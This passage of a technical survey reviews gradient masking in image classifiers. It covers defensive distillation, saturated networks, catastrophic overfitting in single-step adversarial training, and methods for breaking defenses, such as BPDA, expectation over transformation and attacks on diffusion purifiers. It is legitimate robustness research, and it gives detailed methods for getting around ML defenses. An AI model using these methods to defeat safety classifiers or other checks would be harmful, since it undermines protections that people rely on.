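| Distortion bound in training | Distortion bound in the attack | Direct attack | Attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
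| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |

When they trained with a bound of 0.3, the substitute attack succeeded in only 1.31% of cases in one test and 10.30% in another. They concluded that training against small changes can simply mask the gradient, while training against larger ones can block the transferred images. The evidence for the second claim comes from a single-step attack, which is a weak test. Later researchers studied how adversarial training itself can cause gradient masking.

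In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain the term "gradient masking" more narrowly. They apply it to defenses that try to make a model less sensitive to small input changes, and say that the name comes from minimizing the gradients during training. This explanation fits deep contractive networks, an earlier defense that adds a penalty for large gradients to the training loss, but not the nearest-neighbor classifier, which has no gradients to minimize. The definition in the black-box paper is more useful because it concerns what the attacker finds, regardless of how the defense produces that result.

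*SoK* also concludes more generally that an attacker can use transfer to evade a defense that interferes with the search for adversarial examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place. The nearest-neighbor figures show that transfer does not work reliably, but the distinction between hiding errors and removing them has lasted. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) extends the term "gradient masking" to gradients that are too small, too noisy or point the wrong way, whether or not the defender intended this. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the design of the defense.

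### Saturated networks and rounding errors

Gradients can vanish when units inside a network operate in the flat parts of their response curves, as well as when the output scores are large. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, added a training penalty that pushed units into these flat parts. These networks resisted the fast gradient sign method better than adversarially trained ones. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported relative robustness to stronger, multi-step attacks, and attributed it to the way the networks represented images.

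Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained small networks with this penalty and found that more than 98% of the gradient entries in a network of sigmoid units were exactly zero. The rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, small enough to be rounding errors. For 97.9% of images every entry was zero, so the fast gradient sign method returned the image unchanged. On the remaining images, it succeeded 62% of the time.

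Biggio and colleagues had noticed in 2013 that flat regions could stall an attack on a neural network. The saturated networks were so flat that rounding could make the computed slope exactly zero. A sigmoid unit with an input of 50 should output a number very slightly below 1, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, which makes the computed slope zero. If the attacker reduces the input to 5, the output is still 0.993, but the slope is 0.0066.

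Brendel and Bethge used this trick to repair the attack. They reduced the gain of the sigmoids, the factor that multiplies each unit's input, only while computing the gradient, and then tested the altered image on the original network. In networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, they found that the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the final scores, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with distillation.

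| Network with the penalty | Accuracy on unaltered images | After the ordinary attack | After the repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU units | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The repaired attack still took only one step and allowed the same size of change, so nearly all of the apparent robustness in these networks came from the gradient calculation. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that their attack would work on the original networks. They claimed only that Nayebi and Ganguli had not yet ruled out a numerical explanation.

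### A revised distillation and later cases

Papernot and McDaniel, two of the inventors of defensive distillation, conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade it. They wrote that masking had destroyed the gradients that attacks rely on but had not reduced the model's error. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, so training no longer inflates the scores.

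The new version replaces the soft labels with a measure of uncertainty. The first network processes each training image several times with different units switched off, and the variation in its scores measures its uncertainty. The second network has an extra "outlier" label. Its training target for each image assigns probability to that label in proportion to the first network's uncertainty, and the rest to the correct label. An additional term in the training loss is meant to protect against very small changes.

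Papernot and McDaniel checked for masking by comparing direct attacks with attacks transferred from substitute models, both with and without the defense. On MNIST the error rates were similar, which they took as a sign that the new version was less likely to mask its gradients. This was a better test than the one in 2015, but similar rates could also mean that both kinds of attack were weak. An optimization attack could still evade the defended network at some settings, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary network. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary.

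Defenses that soften labels have continued to raise suspicions of gradient masking. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues tried a simpler alternative to distillation, now called label smoothing, which gives the correct label a target of 0.9 and each wrong label a small positive value. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST, although another group found that smoothing gave some protection against the fast gradient sign method. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found hints of masking in three newer defenses that use label smoothing: Feature Scattering, AvMixup and Mixup-Inference. Its attack takes gradients from a surrogate model that does not mask them, much like the method that worked against distillation.

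Saturation is still a known cause of gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a saturated softmax as its example of how a defense can produce zero loss and zero gradients, and calls masking one of the most common reasons a defense looks effective but later fails.

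## Gradient masking learned during adversarial training

Defensive distillation hid a network's gradients by inflating its scores. Adversarial training doesn't inflate scores, but it can also leave a network with gradients that are useless to an attacker. The attack images come from the network being trained, so the training loss can fall either because the network classifies those images better or because the attack gets worse.

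### Two solutions to one training problem

Finding the most harmful permitted change to an image takes many gradient steps, so early attempts at adversarial training on ImageNet used a single step. Let $x_{\text{step}}$ be the image that a single-step attack makes from $x$, and let $h$ be the network. Training then minimizes $L(h(x_{\text{step}}), y)$. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a flexible enough network can do this in two very different ways. In the robust solution,

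$$L(h(x_{\text{step}}), y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h(x'), y) \;\approx\; 0$$

so the attack finds nearly the worst permitted change, and even that does little harm. In the degenerate solution,

$$L(h(x_{\text{step}}), y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h(x'), y)$$

so harmful changes exist, but the attack misses them.

Suppose an image has one pixel with the value 0.5, and the attacker may change it by 0.1. The loss is 4 at 0.6 and 0.1 at 0.4. If the loss slopes upward at 0.5, the attack moves the pixel to 0.6 and finds the error. Training can then lower the loss at 0.6. But training can instead bend the loss curve slightly around 0.5, so that it slopes downward there. The attack then moves the pixel to 0.4, where the loss is only 0.1, and the error at 0.6 remains.

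Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate solution with reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its objective through behavior its designers did not intend. The designers want a network that withstands every permitted change, but the objective counts only the changes that the attack finds, which depend partly on the network's weights.

This is more than ordinary overfitting to one attack, because the attack itself produces weaker images. If the network had only learned to resist the images it trained on, images made by attacking it should still fool other networks as often as before. Tramèr and colleagues found that an undefended network mislabeled 39.2% of the images made on an ordinary network, but only 31.1% of those made on an adversarially trained copy.

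### The evidence on ImageNet

The adversarially trained network came from Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, who had trained it against a single-step attack with a distortion bound of 16/256. The attack pushes each image toward the label that the network considers least likely. Tramèr and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network of the same design:

| Measure | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
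|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack's loss, as a share of a multi-step attack's | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of the two attacks' changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

(The paper says that the single-step attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, which would make 7% an improvement. It treats 7% as the worse result, however, so the figures must be shares of the highest loss found.)

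A cosine similarity of 1 means two changes point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The single step on the adversarially trained network was therefore almost unrelated to the direction a longer search would take. The loss surface curved sharply close to each image, and an attacker could not fix this by rescaling the scores. The gradient had grown, so the surface was not flat like the one defensive distillation produces.

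Error rates under attack confirm that the network's apparent robustness was misleading:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, transferred from another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random start, then a single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps, no random start | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The defense looks almost perfect against the white-box single-step attack, but adversarial images made on a separate network without the defense caused more errors, even though attacks normally weaken when transferred between networks.

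Tramèr and colleagues designed the random-start attack to get away from the curved region before computing a gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(r), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L)$$

Here $r$ is random noise and $\alpha$ is half of $\epsilon$. The attacker takes a random step and then a gradient step, each using half of the permitted change, and still computes only one gradient. Against the adversarially trained network, this beat an attack that took two gradient steps, so at the original image a random direction was more useful than the gradient. On a second, larger network, the attack with two gradient steps did slightly better (41.6% against 37.5%).

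As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues tried training a network against the random-start attack on MNIST. The network classified more than 90% of the random-start images correctly, but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, uses some attack images that don't depend on the network being trained. The developer alternates between images made on that network and images made on other networks, which he has trained beforehand and no longer changes. Adjusting the weights of the network in training cannot weaken an attack made on another network, so the only way to reduce the loss on those images is to classify them correctly.

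Doing this with three outside networks reduced the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%. The single-step attack produced 18% of the multi-step attack's loss, up from 7% and close to the 19% for the ordinary network. A larger network trained in the same way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defenses.

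Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that random-start and multi-step attacks with white-box access did about as much damage to the ensemble-trained network as to the earlier adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that ensemble training gave a robust accuracy of 1.3% under the strongest of the paper's white-box attacks, compared with 0.7% for a network with no defense. Ensemble training had largely restored the single-step gradient by one measure but added almost no white-box robustness, so removing gradient masking does not by itself make a network robust.

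The black-box result also weakened when Kannan and colleagues made attack images on a network trained against a multi-step attack. These images cut the defended network's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. The theoretical guarantee for ensemble training had covered only future attacks not much stronger than those used in training.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues made those images on a network with a new defense, adversarial logit pairing. It adds a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the raw scores $f$ of a clean image $x_i$ and its attacked version $\tilde x_i$:

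$$\text{training loss} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\|f(x_i) - f(\tilde x_i)\right\|^2$$

where $m$ is the number of images in a batch and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They reported a robust accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet under white-box targeted attacks, against 3.9% for their version of multi-step adversarial training without the penalty. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

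The penalty can be small for either reason Tramèr and colleagues had identified. The scores may be stable under every permitted change, or the attack may have found a change that barely affects them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 reduced its accuracy significantly. The same attack with up to 1,000 steps cut accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lower near the image.

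Engstrom and colleagues also noted that the training departed from the usual min-max problem in two ways. The loss included clean images, and the training attack aimed for a particular wrong label instead of the highest loss on the correct one. They did not test which of these mattered. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said their published figures came from other, unreleased networks.

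That qualification turned out to matter. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, objected that the released ImageNet network had trained on clean images plus the penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the penalty with training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They tested both versions, along with two cheaper methods from the same paper that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing pulls together the scores of randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large scores. On MNIST the robust accuracies were:

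| Training method | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training on half the images | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |

The low-compute methods had only made adversarial examples harder to find. For some images, the attack succeeded from just a few of the 10,000 starting points. Adversarial logit pairing kept a small advantage over adversarial training alone, which varied with the dataset and training recipe. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this advantage reflected real robustness or a remaining distortion of the loss surface.

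### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training remained attractive because it is so much cheaper. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it could work after all if the attack began at a random point anywhere within the distortion bound. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD:

| Starting point in training | Step size | Robust accuracy |
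|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 38.86% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 0.00% |

Training with a seven-step attack reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

The zeros come from a sudden failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trains normally for many epochs (passes through the training images) and becomes fairly robust. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy against PGD drops to zero, while it classifies the single-step images better than ever. Tramèr and colleagues had examined networks only after training, so they did not see the sudden drop.

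Wong and colleagues also repeated the earlier random-start method on MNIST with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so some runs collapsed and others did not. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues reported is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs in general. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

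They thought that the random start helped by exposing the network to a greater variety of changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, ruled this out by training with multi-step PGD but removing the variety, forcing every pixel to change by exactly the maximum amount. Robust accuracy stayed at about 50%. The random start helped because, when followed by clipping, it made the average change smaller, and a single gradient is more accurate over a shorter distance. Shortening the ordinary step to 7/255 worked about as well (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping). Even with a random start, robust accuracy again fell to 0% when the bound was raised to 10/255.

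Their measurements during one collapse closely match the degenerate solution. Accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image $x$ and the gradient at a random nearby point $x+\eta$, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

The failure does not require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with a single layer of four filters, one of which had turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not find particular filters to blame, so they added a general penalty to the training loss:

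$$1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(x, y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta, y)\right)$$

GradAlign prevented the collapse in CIFAR-10 tests, even at a bound of 32/255, but it made single-step training about three times slower, which cancels most of the time saved by using a single step.

### Causes and remedies since 2025

Researchers still disagree about why the collapse happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share, though this may be a symptom rather than a cause. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network output a particular label. The single-step attack computes its change to the image from the correct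 label, so on this account the change can carry a pattern that gives the network a clue to the class. One of their collapsed networks classified 76.62% of single-step images correctly and 0.00% of PGD images. Retraining on clean images helped, but the collapse later returned. A penalty on weights far from their layer's average kept training stable.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches to catch the collapse. Between two saves, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed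 about three-quarters of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift because nothing in the training loss pulls them back.

Pan's account differs from that of Tramèr and colleagues, in which training favors the degenerate solution because it lowers the training loss. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 measurements, in which accuracy on single-step images doubled. Part of the difference may come from Pan's use of heavily softened labels, which keep the loss well above zero even for a perfect network. The lack of a restoring force also doesn't explain what pushes the weights. Pan concedes that in plain single-step training the drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too.

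Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. The underlying training method includes the same kind of penalty as adversarial logit pairing. Without the resets, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5% under AutoAttack. With them, none of the four runs collapsed, and accuracy averaged 50.45%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. A reset can also come too late. In one run, a threshold of ten points delayed it by an epoch. By then the running average had deteriorated too, and the network finished at 7.94%.

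*SORA* (2026) sorts earlier remedies into those that add randomness, those that penalize irregular behavior and those that adapt the step size. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods under identical conditions. On CIFAR-10, the single-step method LIET reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after 43 minutes of training, while multi-step training with weight averaging reached 50.49% after 117 minutes. The best single-step methods therefore nearly match multi-step training on this dataset, but not all are reliable. Another method, ELLE, averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points over three runs. Those AutoAttack figures would fit two runs near 47% and one that collapsed to near 3%.

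Developers can usually detect a collapse by running a multi-step attack during training, but the attack must be strong enough. Wong and colleagues used five steps on a single batch. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack but collapsed under a ten-step attack. Even a ten-step attack missed one failure, in which the network kept 59.2% robust accuracy against that attack on held-out images but had only 7.57% against AutoAttack on the test set.

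## Obfuscated gradients and the attacks that overcome them

Adversarial training can unintentionally leave a network with misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defense causes the problem. For example, if a defender rounds every pixel before classifying an image, the gradient is zero whatever the network has learned, even if the defender did not intend the rounding to block attacks.

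The distinction helps an attacker because he can study a defense's design. Once he knows which part spoils the gradient, he can work around that part and run an ordinary attack on the rest.

### Three types of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three types:

- Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect. They arise when a defense includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable.
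- Stochastic gradients arise when a defense makes random choices at test time. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, and the defender then classifies the image with another.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, usually because a defense runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next run.

Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so the gradient through a long computation can become extremely small or large. A hundred steps with a slope of 0.8 each give a total slope of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, while a hundred with a slope of 1.2 give about $8 \times 10^{7}$.

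A defense can belong to several types, for instance if it picks pixels at random and then rounds them. Athalye and colleagues also count a gradient as shattered if every operation is differentiable but following the gradient does not lead to a high loss. This affects an attack algorithm in the same way as the masking that a network can learn in training, but it has a different cause.

### Backward-pass differentiable approximation

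The remedy for shattered gradients comes from a method for training networks with units that output 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training gets no useful gradient for the weights that feed into these units. In a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton proposed computing the gradient as if each unit passed its input through unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls this the straight-through estimator. The estimate is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of such units, but not necessarily after passing through several layers.

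Athalye and colleagues applied the same idea to attacks. Many defenses put a filter $g$ in front of a classifier $f$ to remove adversarial changes. The filter has to leave ordinary images roughly as they were, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker filters the current image $\hat x$, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and uses that gradient to change the unfiltered image.

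Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.62 and 0.31. The defense rounds them to one decimal place, giving $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, and the classifier computes the score

$$2a - 3b = 1.2 - 0.9 = 0.3$$

The sign of the score determines the label. The true gradient is zero because a tiny change to either pixel doesn't change its rounded value. If the attacker treats rounding as the identity, he gets the gradient (2, −3). To lower the score, he moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction opposite the sign of its gradient entry, which gives (0.52, 0.41). The defense rounds this to (0.5, 0.4), so the score becomes 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the label changes.

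The identity is a good stand-in here even though its slope is 1 and the slope of rounding is 0. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change, but the attacker moves each pixel by 0.1, and over that distance the rounded value also moves by 0.1. The stand-in does not make a robust classifier look vulnerable. If the threat model allowed changes of only 0.02, both pixels would round to the same values as before, so the classifier would be robust on this image and the attack would fail.

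The general method, backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works for a troublesome operation anywhere in the network. Let $f^i$ be a layer without a useful derivative, $u$ its input, and $v$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The attacker chooses a smooth function $g$ with $g(u) \approx f^i(u)$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the real network forward on the current image, including $f^i$.
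2. Compute the gradient backward as usual until it reaches the output of $f^i$, which gives $v$.
3. Pass $v$ through the derivative of $g$ instead of the derivative of $f^i$. In symbols, compute $J_g(u)^\top v$, where $J_g(u)$ is the matrix of $g$'s slopes at $u$.
4. Continue backward to the image and take an ordinary PGD step.
5. Repeat from the new image.

If the stand-in is the identity, $J_g(u)^\top v$ is $v$. For a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, the attacker can use a ramp that rises gradually between the two values. For a complicated filter, the attacker can train a neural network to approximate it.

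The attacker uses the stand-in only in the backward pass because he needs to know what the real defense does to his image. If he also removed the rounding from the forward pass, he might stop at (0.46, 0.34), which scores 0.92 − 1.02 = −0.10 without rounding. The real defense rounds this image to (0.5, 0.3) and scores it 0.1, so the label has not changed. Running the real operation forward also lets him compute the slopes of all later layers at the values those layers will receive. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

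BPDA uses approximate gradients, so it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. It can also help when a layer is differentiable but its true gradient is not useful for finding adversarial examples.

### Expectation over transformation

The remedy for stochastic gradients began as a way to fool classifiers with real objects. An adversarial image often stops working when someone prints it and photographs it from a new angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treated changes of viewpoint, lighting and camera noise as random transformations $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$. They looked for an altered object $x'$ that would work on average over all of them:

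$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y' \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P(y' \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label $y'$ that the attacker wants. The distance $d$ measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for that difference.

For three-dimensional objects, the attack altered only the surface pattern. Once the pose is fixed, every pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of points in the pattern plus a constant, so the rendering is easy to differentiate. Each step averaged the loss over 40 poses, at least eight of them new.

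They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to look like a rifle to the classifier and a baseball designed to look like an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints:

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time. An object usually needed a larger change when the range of transformations was wider.

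The same method, expectation over transformation (EOT), works when the defender makes the random changes. Suppose a defense applies transformation $t_k$ with probability $p_k$. The attacker wants to raise the average loss, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla_x \sum_k p_k\, L\big(f(t_k(x))\big) = \sum_k p_k\, \nabla_x L\big(f(t_k(x))\big)$$

This holds if the probabilities don't depend on $x$. With a continuous range of transformations, the sums become integrals, and under mild smoothness conditions the exchange still works:

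$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, L\big(f(t(x))\big) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x L\big(f(t(x))\big) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x))\big)$$

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by making $N$ random draws, computing an ordinary gradient for each, and averaging the gradients. He makes new draws at every step, because an image optimized for one fixed set of draws may fail on others.

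Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 on half the draws and −1 on the rest. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but a single draw misleads him half the time. If he averages ten draws, of which $k$ give +3, the total is

$$3k - (10-k) = 4k - 10$$

This is negative only when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2. There are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 such outcomes out of 1,024, so the average misleads him about 5.5% of the time. With 20 draws, this falls to about 0.6%.

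Averaging requires many draws when the useful part of the gradient is small compared with the noise. If the two values were +2.1 and −1.9, their mean would be +0.1, and the average of ten draws would have the wrong sign about 38% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take roughly a thousand draws.

### Reparameterization and combined attacks

Athalye and colleagues handle vanishing and exploding gradients by avoiding the long computation. Suppose a defense cleans an input with a filter $g$ that runs a loop of many small corrections. The attacker looks for a simple differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the filter leaves alone:

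$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

The attacker writes the input as $x = h(z)$ and searches over $z$. Since the filter does not change such inputs, the attacker can differentiate $f(h(z))$ and ignore the filter's loop.

For example, imagine a filter that moves any point in a plane, in many small steps, to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. The attacker sets $h(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$, which is always on the circle, and searches over the angle $z$. Some real defenses similarly replace an image with the closest one that a generator network $G$ can produce. The attacker then solves

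$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier makes an error. The result resembles the original image $x$ and already lies among the generator's images.

The method works only if the filter leaves those images unchanged. Against one such defense, it worked on a version with perfect projection but failed in practice, because the real filter's search was imprecise and altered the attacker's images. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead.

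The attacks can also be combined. If a filter is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker runs it $N$ times, treats each run as the identity in the backward pass, and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(x))\Big|_{x = g_j(\hat x)}$$

where $g_j$ is the filter with its $j$-th set of random choices. This combination, BPDA with EOT, became a common test for filters that try to remove adversarial changes.

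### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a filter called DiffPure. It first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; \varepsilon$$

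and then removes the noise step by step before classifying the result. The setting $\alpha$ involves a compromise, since there must be enough noise to drown out the adversarial change but not so much that the object disappears.

DiffPure is hard to attack because it is randomized throughout, it may run a large network 100 times in a row, and no simple function approximates it. Ordinary backpropagation must also store the intermediate results of every step in memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that this takes up to 25 gigabytes for just five steps of a 2-gigabyte model.

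Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation in a fixed amount of memory. Using these gradients, AutoAttack with a distortion bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 left DiffPure with a robust accuracy of 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. DiffPure scored 81.40% under BPDA with EOT, so BPDA was already the weaker attack in the original paper.

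### Poor stand-ins for a purifier

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, also questioned the adjoint method, which is exact in theory but whose accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. They replaced the method with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, which makes ordinary backpropagation possible. They made the attack images with this shorter process and tested them on the real purifier.

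DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. GDMP, which guides the denoising toward the original image, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. DISCO, a purifier that is not a diffusion model, also fell, from 47.18% under BPDA to zero when Lee and Kim used its actual gradients.

The choice of attack also mattered. Even with the better gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, while PGD with EOT left it with 46.84%. AutoAttack is a standard test for adversarially trained networks, which usually involve no randomness.

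*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA does badly against diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression change an image only slightly, so the identity is a reasonable stand-in for them, but a diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean images. Training a better stand-in is also difficult. *Keep It Real* describes training a network to imitate a diffusion purifier. This took about 2,000 hours of GPU time, and the attack still failed, probably because the network could not reproduce how much the purifier's output varies between runs. An attack with exact gradients succeeded on a weaker purifier that used only nine steps.

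### Randomness and conflicting gradients

Nie and colleagues also tested a version of DiffPure that makes no random choices while denoising. Its robust accuracy was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the random version. They thought randomness made the defense stronger, but it may have made the attack weaker instead. Lee and Kim's result supports the second explanation, since their attack reduced the random version's robust accuracy to within seven points of the non-random version's. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) controlled for the randomness and found that purification added 23.7% robustness on CIFAR-10, compared with about 70% without that control, or 46% under EOT. It attributes the remaining gain to the way purification compresses the range of possible images.

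More draws don't always solve the problem, because different draws may have different weaknesses. In 2024, Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer*, called this the gradient dilemma. Suppose half the draws fail when the change $r$ to a pixel is near +1, and the other half when it is near −1. Their losses are

$$L_A = 1-(r-1)^2, \qquad L_B = 1-(r+1)^2$$

The average of the two losses is $-r^2$, which is highest at $r = 0$, where both are zero. EOT therefore leaves the input unchanged. At $r = 1$ the loss for half the draws would be 1, so an attacker who ignored the other half would do better. Wang and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the two best changes are far enough apart, relative to the height and sharpness of the two peaks.

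Their attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives those draws more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purifier's output and backpropagates the result through only one purification. DiffPure's accuracy, averaged over ten purifications of each image, was 52.73% under PGD with EOT and 42.54% under the new attack. When Wang and colleagues replaced the purifier's derivative with the identity in their own attack and changed nothing else, DiffPure's accuracy rose by 27 percentage points. This is good evidence that the identity is a poor substitute for a diffusion purifier's derivative.

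They also counted the images that DiffPure classified correctly on all ten purifications, since an attacker may be able to submit an image repeatedly. Only 22.66% passed under attack. The test is harsh because the random noise alone sometimes causes an error, and 76.56% passed without any attack.

### Errors in the attack code

The main alternative to a stand-in is checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This gives exact gradients with much less memory. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing with many draws and attack steps after finding earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient.

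In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found that earlier code for computing gradients through purifiers contained mistakes that weakened attacks. In some programs, rounding probably caused the backward pass to recompute each step at a slightly different time setting from the forward pass, and these differences accumulated. The code for DiffHammer ran the purifier forward in short steps but computed the gradient over longer ones, which corrupted the gradient. BPDA also uses different functions in the two passes, but it usually replaces a single operation with a close match. Lee and Kim's surrogate worked with the shorter process in both passes, so BPDA's rule of using the substitute only in the backward pass does not suit every long purifier.

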